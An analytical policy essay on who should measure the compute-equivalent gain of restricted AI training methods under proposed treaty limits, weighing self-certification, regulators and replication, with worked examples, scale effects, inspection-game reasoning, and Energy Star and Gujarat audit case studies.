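# Who should measure the gain from restricted machine learning research: self-certification and third-party replication

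## The rule, the measurement and the three possible measurers

Compute-equivalent gain, a measure of progress in machine learning, is the factor by which a new training method reduces the computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance. A method with a gain of 2× gets the same result with half the computation. Researchers devised the measure to compare techniques and forecast progress. It now matters for policy too, because some proposals for halting the most advanced AI would restrict research that greatly reduces the computation needed for training. Applying such a rule would require estimating how much computation a given method saves.

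The researchers who developed the method, a national regulator or an international body could produce that figure. The choice is awkward because the researchers know the method best but would have to stop their work if the figure were high.

### Why a cap on training compute leaves a gap

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Proposals for a halt often start from a ceiling on it. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, compares eight proposals. Four of them prohibit training above a specific limit, which varies from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Compute suits a treaty because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised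 chips, which inspectors can hope to find and count.

A ceiling on compute limits an input, though, and the worry is about capability. If methods improve, the same 10^24 FLOP buys a more capable model every year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, work from a historical estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. Their text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that advocates a halt. It prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip.)

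Suppose 16 chips is the right cut-off today. At 3× a year, the cluster that could do the same damage shrinks to 0.6 of a chip after three years and 0.07 of a chip after five. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by the fifth year inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

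The rate is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. A post in the Gradient Updates newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of about 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and its author warns that the underlying data are thin. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found much slower progress at small compute scales than the headline estimates imply. Slower progress would postpone the home-computer problem but not remove it, since even a steady 2× a year would cut the number of chips needed from 16 to one in four years.

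Averages also hide jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, by itself cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of progress. A treaty body can anticipate a steady decline and adjust, but it may not have time to adjust to a jump.

One response is to keep lowering the compute ceiling. Miotti's treaty takes this approach, with a conference at least once a year to review the threshold. But a lower ceiling constrains only monitored chips, so *The Closing Window* treats the movement of dangerous training to small, unmonitored clusters as a separate problem. A ceiling would also have to be very tight to dramatically slow algorithmic progress, according to Barnett (2025) in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett also concluded that caps probably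 need to be combined with other measures, such as legal frameworks.

Scher and colleagues therefore argue for the more intrusive response of restricting the research, though they concede that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They reason that capability grows from both compute and algorithms, so progress in one can make up for a limit on the other.

### Two wordings of Article VIII

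MIRI's research restriction has two versions, both numbered Article VIII. One is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It restricts improvements to the methods used to create frontier models (the most capable general models of their time) if the improvements would raise capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". The clause sets no minimum size, so an official applying it has to recognise an improvement but does not have to measure how large it is. It covers a method that saves 2% of training compute, for example, and one that makes a finished model cheaper to run.

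The version in Scher and colleagues' paper is narrower. It covers training methods for general-purpose systems if they would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems" or significantly increase capabilities toward superintelligence. This clause leaves out savings in running finished models. MIRI's May 2026 summary still quotes the "dramatically reduce" wording. The narrower text fits the drafters' stated aim of restricting as little research as possible.

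The rule also lends itself to measurement, because "dramatically" is a matter of degree. The draft treaty sets no numerical limit and assigns no one to measure. But it creates a Research Controls division, which would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions about the boundary, and sort restricted research into controlled work (which states monitor) and prohibited work (which they ban). The division's rulings could later set a numerical limit that isn't in the treaty.

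The drafters' agreement already provides for a whitelist of approved techniques, the only ones allowed in training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Relying on this list would be simpler than applying a numerical threshold, but somebody would still have to decide whether to add each new technique. If the concern is that a technique reduces the compute needed for training, the amount of compute it saves is the natural evidence to ask for.

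A limit on gain would be a different kind of limit from those in existing proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* lists thresholds that are amounts of compute or processing speeds. The legal precedents that Scher and colleagues offer for Article VIII apply to particular subjects. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covers data on atomic weapons and fissionable material, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies suppress patent applications with national security implications. Neither law applies according to how much a method improves on an older one. However, Scher and colleagues chose these laws as precedents for restricting research and weren't surveying current law, so their list doesn't show whether any other statute or treaty already limits measured gain.

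### Defining and calculating the gain

The term comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. The benefits show up on different tests, and five percentage points on one test may mean far more than five on another, so they converted every improvement into training compute. For a model with training compute C that uses the technique, they estimated the compute C′ that the same kind of model would need to perform equally well without it. The gain is C′/C.

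They relied on published results instead of running their own experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a fairly small language model with access to tools such as a calculator and a search engine, outperformed GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20×.

Gundlach and colleagues apply the idea to training methods and let the gain vary with the amount of compute. They compare a new method with a baseline, which is a fixed training recipe. If the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of the baseline with compute C, then f(C) is the gain at C. This definition fixes the baseline's compute, whereas Davidson and colleagues fix the improved model's compute and ask how much the plain model would need. The two procedures give the same ratio for a single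 pair of matched runs. But a gain quoted "at 10^21 FLOP" can differ between them if the writer doesn't specify whether that is the baseline's compute or the improved model's.

As an example, let the baseline reach a chosen level of performance with 1.0×10^21 FLOP, and let the new method reach it with 6×10^20. Then:

f(C) = (1.0×10^21) / (6×10^20) ≈ 1.67×

Suppose that a rule restricts any result whose gain exceeds a limit of 1.5×. (The figure is illustrative; neither MIRI draft contains it.) A gain of 1.5× corresponds to a saving of one third. The new method saves 40%, so the rule restricts it.

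The verdict depends on how well the baseline is tuned. If somebody finds better settings and the baseline reaches the same performance with 9×10^20 FLOP, 10% less than before, the gain falls to exactly 1.5× and the method is no longer above the limit, even though the method itself hasn't changed. The measurer decides how much effort to put into tuning the baseline.

Real methods fall on both sides of such a line. Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time in a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error, on text outside the training data.

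| Change of component | Measured gain | Position against a 1.5× limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block instead of after it (RMSNorm in both cases) | 1.87× | Above |
| AdamW instead of SGD as the optimiser, the procedure that updates the model's parameters | 1.67× | Above |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× | Below |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17× | Below |

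These are standard methods rather than breakthroughs, and most of the innovations in the study contributed less than 1.5×. A rule would also have to define what counts as one method. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, they measured a difference of 1.33×, although the individual gains implied 3.55×. A bundle could therefore stay under a limit that one of its parts would exceed alone. The 1.33× figure comes from curves fitted across several model sizes. Individual training curves give 2.7× for the same comparison, which is well over the limit.

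The measure also covers methods that the rule would not. Davidson and colleagues estimate that including a few solved examples in a prompt gives a gain of more than 26× on one set of language tasks. MIRI's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting because prompting does not change the model's parameters.

### Three measurers and three ways of checking

Under self-certification, researchers measure the gain from their own result and send an authority a signed statement of the figure, called a certificate. This is the least disruptive arrangement because the researchers hold the code, understand the method and have often already compared it with a baseline.

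A national regulator could take the measurements in its own laboratory, or receive certificates and test a sample of them. Under the MIRI draft, each state would give a domestic agency responsibility for research restrictions, although measurement is not among the agency's listed duties. An international body could do the same work for all the parties, or only check what national regulators report. A workable system might well combine these arrangements.

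Whoever measures the gain should not count on other controls to reveal the research, and an authority might first learn of the method from a certificate. Both runs in the example use less than 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the MIRI draft requires no approval or monitoring. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities, could complete the baseline run in under 18 hours at their full rated speed. Actual training is slower but would still take only days.

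Outsiders can test a certificate by replication, meaning any repeat of the measurement by someone other than the researchers. How much this proves depends on which parts of the researchers' work the checker reuses. Suppose the researchers in the example had chosen a poor learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the model. Their method would then have needed 7×10^20 FLOP, and they would have certified a gain of 1.43×, safely under the limit.

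In a re-run, the checker runs the researchers' own code again with the same data and settings, and will get about 1.43×. This usefully rules out an invented or miscopied figure, but it does not detect the poor learning rate. The MIRI draft includes a similar check for a different purpose. Its technical body could re-run the workloads that operators of monitored chips declare, to confirm that the declarations are accurate.

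In a re-measurement, the checker keeps the researchers' method but chooses the tuning and the scales. A better learning rate might reduce the requirement to 6×10^20 FLOP, revealing the gain of 1.67×. Earlier evidence suggests that tuning can matter this much. Researchers long considered SGD inherently worse than Adam, a close relative of AdamW, for training transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found only a very small gap under the right settings. They acknowledge that undiscovered settings could also shrink some of the gains they measured.

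In a re-implementation, the checker rebuilds the method from its description, without the researchers' code. This can reveal that a gain came from an undeclared detail of the original program. A failure is harder to interpret here than in the other checks, because the claim may be wrong, the description may be vague, or the checker may have made a mistake.

The 1.43× certificate is an example of an understated gain, a certified figure lower than the method can deliver. The researchers may have chosen the poor setting on purpose or stopped tuning early, and the certificate looks the same either way. We therefore begin by comparing what each measurer could establish about a method and how each could benefit from a wrong figure. Researchers keep their project if the figure is low, and a regulator may have a domestic industry to protect.

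Cost also matters, since a thorough re-measurement takes many training runs for every result and somebody has to decide how many results deserve one. Confidentiality matters too, because a checker needs access to the method, and the agreement is meant to stop the spread of methods that sharply cut the cost of training. Finally, the measurement has to be credible abroad. Scher and colleagues assume so little trust between the United States and China that each would run its own verification effort alongside the shared one. A certificate that satisfies an American regulator would still have to persuade officials in Beijing, who may never see the code behind it.

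## Why staying below a limit is harder to certify than exceeding it

One good training run can show that a method exceeds a limit on gain, but no number of disappointing runs can fully show that it stays below the limit. Researchers who want to continue a project under such a rule have to show that they are below the limit, which is harder. A regulator or an international body that wants to clear a method faces the same difficulty.

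### The argument step by step

In the example above, the baseline reaches a chosen loss with 1.0×10^21 FLOP, and the illustrative limit is 1.5×. Dividing the compute by the limit gives 6.67×10^20 FLOP. A method exceeds the limit if it can reach the same loss with less than that. The argument then has four steps:

1. A method's gain depends on the least compute with which it can match the baseline, using the best settings anyone could choose.
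2. A successful run proves that the compute it used is enough. If the new method matches the baseline with 6×10^20 FLOP, its gain is at least 1.67×, whatever happens in other runs.
3. A run that needs more compute shows only that those particular settings need more. Other settings might need less.
4. The method complies only if no settings at all match the baseline with less than 6.67×10^20 FLOP. Nobody can try every combination, so test runs alone cannot prove compliance.

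The law should refer to the best settings rather than typical ones, because the restriction exists to stop somebody from training a dangerous model on a small cluster, and that person would use the best settings they could find. Gundlach and colleagues describe the gains of individual components as comparisons of the best performance within their own search. A wider search is always possible, and it might find different gains. They list about two dozen settings for their transformer but swept only the learning rate systematically across model sizes. Trying every combination of three values for ten settings would take 59,049 runs.

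A claim that the gain is "at least" some amount can also be wrong, because a better-tuned baseline would lower the ratio. A run proves a minimum gain only if the rule fixed the baseline's compute in advance. Luck also affects any single run, but repeating it a few times mostly corrects for this.

Researchers can sometimes show by reasoning, without testing, that a method's gain can't exceed some limit. FlashAttention, for instance, reorganises a calculation inside the transformer so that the chip moves less data, without changing what the network computes. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) therefore put its formal gain at 1× in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, even though it cut the training time of their larger model from 484 to 320 minutes. This reasoning doesn't work for most of the methods that a rule on gain would cover, because they do change what the network computes or how it learns.

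### False certificates and uninformative ones

Suppose the researchers in the example do even less tuning than before. Their method now needs 7.5×10^20 FLOP to match the baseline, and they certify a gain of 1.33×, well below the limit. Their logs correctly record the compute the run used and the loss it reached, and an inspector who re-runs the code will get 1.33× again.

Suppose instead that the researchers had matched the baseline with 6×10^20 FLOP but reported 7.5×10^20 on the form. That certificate would be false, and the logs or a re-run could expose it. The certificate from the poorly tuned run is true, but it establishes only that the gain is at least 1.33×, and the authority needs to know whether the gain is above 1.5×. Penalties for false statements would deter only the misreporting.

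If the form asks only for a measured gain, researchers can make both runs, report the slower one, and still file a true certificate. Asking for the highest gain found in any run would make that certificate false, and complete logs would show it. But this wording doesn't help if the researchers never made the faster run.

A failed replication doesn't prove compliance either. If a checker re-measures the method with independent tuning and gets 1.38×, that is some evidence of compliance, because the checker might have found better settings but did not. The strength of this evidence depends on how widely and competently the checker searched. A certificate would therefore be more useful if, along with the result, it recorded which settings the researchers varied, over what ranges, and at which model sizes.

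### The gain can change with scale

The example so far has used one amount of baseline compute, but a method's gain can also depend on the size of the training runs, sometimes far more than on tuning. The clearest evidence is a scaling experiment in which Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older design it replaced in language modelling.

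They trained both designs at a range of sizes on C4, a public collection of web text. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. For each design they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes in short trial runs, then fitted a formula that gave a suitable rate for every size. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. From the results they took the best loss at each level of compute and fitted a curve for each design. (Before fitting, they subtracted 1.9 from the loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is not fully predictable.)

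The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9× at an adjusted loss of 3.4 and 29× at a stricter target of 2.5, which both designs need more compute to reach. The researchers then extended the fitted curves to the amounts of compute in use in 2017, when the transformer appeared, and got a gain of about 77×. The curves imply that each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by roughly 1.9.

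Under an illustrative limit of 10×, a researcher who tested the transformer at the easier target would have certified a gain of 7.9× and continued. Even if the researcher had tuned excellently and reported the result with complete honesty, it would have provided little evidence about the same method's gain at larger scales.

The 77× figure is extrapolated and much less secure than the other two, although the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. The largest transformer in the experiment was about a fiftieth the size of the full 2019 GPT-2. The researchers also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and they accept that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's curve. An earlier version of their study put the three gains at about 6×, 28× and 91×, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). Small changes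 in slope also have large effects when extrapolated this far. Changing the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction moved the researchers' estimate of total progress up to 2023 from 3,360× to as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×.

Gains can also shrink as models grow. Sanderson and colleagues tested several methods in small language models of two sizes:

| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
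|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Multi-query attention, a variant that saves memory | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention, in which each word draws on only some earlier words | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Layer normalisation and rotary encoding are above a 1.5× limit in the smaller model and below it in the larger one. The two attention variants made the smaller model less efficient to train and were close to neutral in the larger one. Their reported gains in the larger model are hard to reconcile with the study's definition, because both variants reached a lower loss than the baseline there, which should give a gain of at least 1×. If the losses are right, both variants went from harmful in the smaller model to slightly useful in the larger one. Two sizes are too few to establish a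 trend, but a rule that doesn't name a scale would let researchers choose one, and whether a change stays below the limit could depend on their choice.

An agreement that also caps training compute narrows the range of scales that matter. If nobody can train above 10^24 FLOP, a gain that appears only at 10^26 is harmless while the cap holds. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that scale-dependent gains weaken the case for restricting research at all, because part of the apparent progress in methods came from growth in compute, so a cap would slow that progress. This is a reasonable argument against a broad restriction, but it doesn't make certificates much easier to trust, since a wide range of scales remains below the cap. If the slope of the LSTM comparison held from 10^18 to 10^24 FLOP, the gain would grow almost fiftyfold.

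### Could the law define the gain by a fixed protocol?

The law could define "gain" as the ratio that a specified procedure yields. A technical annex could set out the baseline, the training text, the model sizes, the target loss and the number of tuning runs. Researchers would then no longer have to make claims about untested settings.

Researchers already use procedures of this kind. Sanderson and colleagues trained each baseline model for 50,000 steps and recorded its final loss. They counted the steps a modified model needed to reach the same loss and divided 50,000 by that number. Compute per step was about the same for both models, so they used this ratio as the gain.

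Under a fixed protocol, compliance is a claim about a short list of runs, which a checker can repeat in full. A certificate that correctly reports those runs fully answers the legal question, and two checkers in different countries should get nearly the same number. These are considerable advantages for a rule that has to survive disputes between rival states.

However, the protocol measures a method's gain only under the conditions in the annex, and an evader who wants to train a powerful model cheaply does not have to follow them. If the method delivers 1.33× under the protocol and 1.67× with better tuning, the evader gets 1.67×, and that is the gain the restriction was meant to limit.

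Research on mixture-of-experts models shows how large the difference can be. These models contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text through only a few of them, so they can have many more parameters with little extra computation. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, compared them with ordinary, or dense, models. In their main experiment, they trained 168 models, each on 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) regardless of its size. The experts helped at every size they tested, but the benefit shrank as models grew. Their formula predicted that even the best of three ways of choosing experts would stop helping, meaning a gain of at most 1×, once each input passed through more than 937 billion parameters.

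Two years later, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, reached the opposite conclusion. They varied the length of training, which Clark and colleagues had held constant, and the size of the individual experts, which researchers usually matched to a standard layer. They attributed the earlier result to the fixed training length, because training every model on the same number of tokens leaves the largest ones badly undertrained, which hurts dense models less. When both kinds of model were trained for a suitable length, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grew with scale. They estimated a gain of 20× for a model trained with 10^20 FLOP, rising above 40× past 10^25 FLOP.

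Their 40× figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest model they trained had 3.7 billion parameters. The size of the gain is still in dispute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) estimated about 7× at 10^22 FLOP, as Forethought reports, and Gundlach and colleagues settled on 2× after reading other comparisons. But *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites later studies of models above 50 billion parameters as evidence that mixture-of-experts models can match or beat dense models with the same computation or less.

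Clark and colleagues acknowledged their simplification, warning that their values held only for 130 billion tokens and that "Results on single sizes cannot be extrapolated." They expected the cut-off to rise with longer training. A legal protocol could easily contain the same kind of simplification, and officials would then rely on its results for years.

Drafters could reduce the problem by requiring tests at several scales and a fitted curve instead of a single number. As Forethought points out, testing at one scale is enough only if one already knows the gain is constant. Drafters could also set the legal limit below the gain that worries them. In the example, the poorly tuned figure of 1.33× is too low by a factor of 1.25, so a modest margin would cover the error. But a margin wide enough to cover the nearly tenfold difference between 7.9× and 77× would restrict a great deal of ordinary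 research.

How often a protocol would mislead depends on the method being tested. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four later changes to the transformer, the scaling curve kept almost the same slope. A small test would probably be adequate for many routine improvements like these. In their study, the large gains that depended on scale came from a new architecture and a better balance between model size and training data. A simple protocol is therefore most likely to understate the gains that matter most for the restriction.

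Tom Davidson, who helped introduce the measure of gain, argues that researchers can predict large-scale results from smaller experiments. Josephson (2025) reports this objection in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and largely accepts it for leading laboratories, but notes that a "small" experiment there may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A checker with similar resources could detect many scale-dependent gains, but the protocol's budget would have to cover runs of that size.

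### The same difficulty in testing AI models

This problem is familiar to evaluators of finished AI models. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type in a benchmark. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. A regulator who had certified the model at 5% would have greatly underestimated the risk, even though the test report was accurate.

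The point is no longer controversial, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it "a commonplace of AI evaluation". If officials ever added a numerical limit on gain to MIRI's draft treaty, they would need the kind of upper bound that Barnett and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, consider unavailable for models.

Some limits of this comparison favour a rule on gain. One new idea about how to use a model can raise its success rate on a task from 5% to 71%, whereas loss tends to change more smoothly as familiar settings vary. Gundlach and colleagues could fit a parabola to the losses at their eight learning rates and take its lowest point as the best rate. A thorough sweep of a known setting can therefore reveal a lot about the values between those tested, but nothing about a setting that nobody has thought to vary, as the size of the experts shows.

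Measuring gain is harder in another respect, because each attempt requires training a model, whereas an evaluator can test a finished model many times. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that drawing out the best performance takes substantial resources even with finished models, and that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. Someone checking a certified gain could therefore spend a limited budget on a few determined attempts to exceed it instead of many repeats of the researchers' own run.

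Barnett and Thiergart allow one partial exception, for cases where the danger is misuse by people. Evaluators then need to consider only the abilities that people could draw out of the model, but they must be better at drawing them out than any attacker. Barnett and Thiergart consider this possible in principle but extremely challenging in practice. A rule on gain could similarly require that nobody with an evader's resources be able to push the method above the limit, which is more achievable than ruling out every possible setting. But the most likely evaders include the people who invented the method, and a checker would have to tune it better than they can. The standard also shifts as knowledge spreads, since a setting that nobody knew about in 2022 may be public by 2024. A certificate of compliance would therefore need a date and a procedure for reopening it when somebody demonstrates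 a higher gain.

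## What researchers and their auditors gain from a low figure

Researchers who develop a training method normally benefit from reporting a large gain, which makes the method easier to publish, attracts funding and helps them find jobs. A limit on the gain reverses this incentive, because researchers whose result exceeds the limit have to stop. Under self-certification, these researchers would measure the gain themselves, even though they have the most to lose from a high figure.

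Researchers could produce either a high or a low figure from real runs. In the running example, someone who wants to publish might tune the new method carefully (6×10^20 FLOP), leave the baseline at its usual settings (1.0×10^21) and report a gain of 1.67×. Someone who wants clearance might tune the baseline instead (9×10^20), leave the new method with its poor learning rate (7×10^20) and report 1.29×. Fixing the baseline in law would not prevent this, because leaving the new method poorly tuned is enough to give the earlier figure of 1.43×, which is still under the illustrative limit.

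### Can the two pressures check each other?

Companies have a similar conflict over profits, since they want to report high earnings to shareholders and low ones to the tax office. An official who sees both figures can ask why they differ. An authority could likewise compare a certificate with the researchers' papers, grant applications and presentations to investors. If a firm tells investors that a method halves its training compute but certifies a gain of 1.3×, the authority has a good reason to measure the gain again.

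The mismatch would not prove the certificate false, because both figures might be accurate. The firm could reply that it gave investors the gain at a larger scale or against an older baseline. The comparison would be more reliable if the law required anyone who publicly claims a gain to file the same measurement, with its baseline and scale.

The wish to impress investors and employers counters the pressure to report a low figure only if someone outside the organisation hears it. A firm that keeps its method secret still gets cheaper training, so it has no need to advertise the gain. A state laboratory has no investors to impress and may publish nothing. The restriction would also reduce the rewards for reporting a large gain. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects a legal ban to cut total effort on frontier AI research to roughly 1–10% of its earlier level,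 an estimate he calls informal and speculative. If it is even roughly right, there would be far fewer investors and employers to impress, and little would counter the pressure towards a low figure.

### When honest filing pays

A simple model of self-reporting treats a low filing as a gamble. Let B be the benefit of filing low, p the chance that the authority checks a certificate, d the chance that a check exposes an understated gain, and F the penalty. Researchers who file low gain B and expect to lose p·d·F. Honest filing pays if:

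p·d·F ≥ B

Suppose the benefit of understating a gain is $10 million, the penalty is $100 million, and a check exposes an understated gain half the time. To deter understatement, the expected penalty, p × 0.5 × $100 million, must be at least $10 million, so the authority has to check at least one certificate in five (p = 0.2). This assumes that researchers who are caught keep the benefit. If they also lose the project, the required rate falls to about 0.18.

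The weak point is d, the chance that a check exposes an understated gain. Re-running the researchers' own code will reproduce an understated figure, so d is close to zero for that kind of check. If d is 0.05, p, the share of certificates checked, would have to be 2, which is impossible, so even checking every certificate would not deter anyone. With these values of B and F, deterrence requires d to be at least 0.1. An authority might therefore do better to improve its checks than to add more of the same kind.

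Raising the penalty to F = 1,000 would mean that only one certificate in fifty had to be checked, but small companies may be unable to pay such a large fine. A checker who gets 1.67× from a method certified at 1.43× also can't tell whether the researchers hid a better setting or missed it. If the law punishes only deliberate deception, the expected penalty is small because intent is hard to prove. If it punishes every understated gain severely, honest researchers could be ruined whenever somebody tunes their method better than they did. A moderate penalty for any understated gain, with a much heavier one for concealment, would at least give researchers a reason to tune properly.

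The benefit of filing a low figure depends on what else the researchers could do with their staff and chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about the use of AI agents in the company's own research, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing resources allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. If researchers can move to permitted work this easily, B may be modest. But a halt would also restrict many of the alternatives, and a start-up with a single promising method may have nothing else to work on. If B rises to 60, the required p is 1.2, so no amount of checking is enough.

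So far the rate of checking has been fixed, but an authority can change it in response to what researchers do. Game theorists call this an inspection game. If everybody files honestly, the authority sees little reason to check and does so less often, which makes filing low worthwhile again. In the standard solution, the authority checks often enough to leave researchers indifferent between filing honestly and filing low (here 20% of certificates), and enough researchers file low to make checking worthwhile. If a check costs 1 and exposing an understated gain is worth 20 to the authority, 10% of researchers file low, because 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1.

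A heavier penalty doesn't reduce the 10% in this model, because the authority responds by checking less. To reduce it, the authority has to commit publicly to a checking rate slightly above 20% and keep to it, even after years in which it finds nothing. That may be hard to defend when budgets are tight.

### Certificates that nobody checks

A test of Energy Star, the US label for energy-efficient products, shows what can happen when p is close to zero. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy run the programme jointly. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes an undercover investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. Its investigators set up four bogus manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and all four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted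 20 fictitious products with invented efficiency data.

Energy Star approved 15 of the products, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. EPA officials said that probably nobody had read its description, because the software flagged products for human review only when their data looked unusual. Even unusual data did not always lead to a proper check. A dehumidifier appeared to be 20% more efficient than the best similar product on the list, so Energy Star asked the manufacturer to confirm the figure, and approved the product when the manufacturer did so by email.

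Only four of the 20 products needed verification by an independent third party, and this verification worked when officials got confirmation from the third party itself. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after contacting the testing institute, which had never tested it, and they rejected a light bulb that lacked certification from a designated laboratory. But they accepted the manufacturer's word that a room air cleaner met a safety standard. The fourth product, a string of decorative lights, was among those that received no answer.

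Officials also told GAO that the forms deterred fraud by warning that false statements were a crime. The warning cited the wrong title of the US Code and appeared on only some of the forms. In the deterrence condition, F may have been large on paper, but p was so low for most products that F hardly mattered.

The investigation shows that a false filing could succeed, but not how many real manufacturers cheated. The investigators didn't test Energy Star's checks on products already in shops, and manufacturers sometimes tested their competitors' products. Complaints from competitors led to a 2008 agreement between the Department of Energy and LG on how to test certain refrigerators, and the department later ordered LG to remove the Energy Star label from some models.

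A rule on gain would lack some of these protections. Competitors can buy a refrigerator and measure its consumption, but they can't buy an unpublished training method. Software that flags unusual figures would help even less than it did with Energy Star, where cheating meant claiming exceptional performance. Researchers who understate a gain would report an ordinary figure. Most of the individual innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested came in below 1.5×, so a false certificate of 1.2× would look like most of the honest ones.

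### Auditors chosen and paid by the firm

A government could require researchers to hire an outside auditor to measure the gain, but an auditor who depends on the researchers for work has a reason to give them the figure they want. The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm, which the plant chose and paid. The rules allowed the regulator to decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and they barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator considered the reports unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were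 probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, and they assigned about half of them at random to a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose one.
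- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, which the auditors there did not expect. According to the repeat readings, 29% of the old system's audit readings falsely showed compliance. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the standard for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. It also led plants to pollute less, especially those with the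 highest emissions.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where they were randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee. Better incentives therefore changed these firms' behavior, and the result doesn't depend on more honest auditors joining the new scheme.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with repeat readings. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can offer a side payment on top of the fixed fee. Duflo and colleagues cite Becker and Stigler's theoretical argument that higher pay reduces corruption among people under supervision, and a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires that found this effect only when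 audits were reasonably likely. The deterrence condition also implies that higher pay works only with some chance of detection, if losing well-paid work is part of the penalty, because a larger F has no effect when p is zero.

The regulator eventually adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), a funder of the evaluation, reports that the regulator's leaders approved changes in 2012 but did not put them into practice until January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now assigns auditors to plants at random across the state, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice. A similar delay could weaken a rule on AI research, where methods may change considerably in three years.

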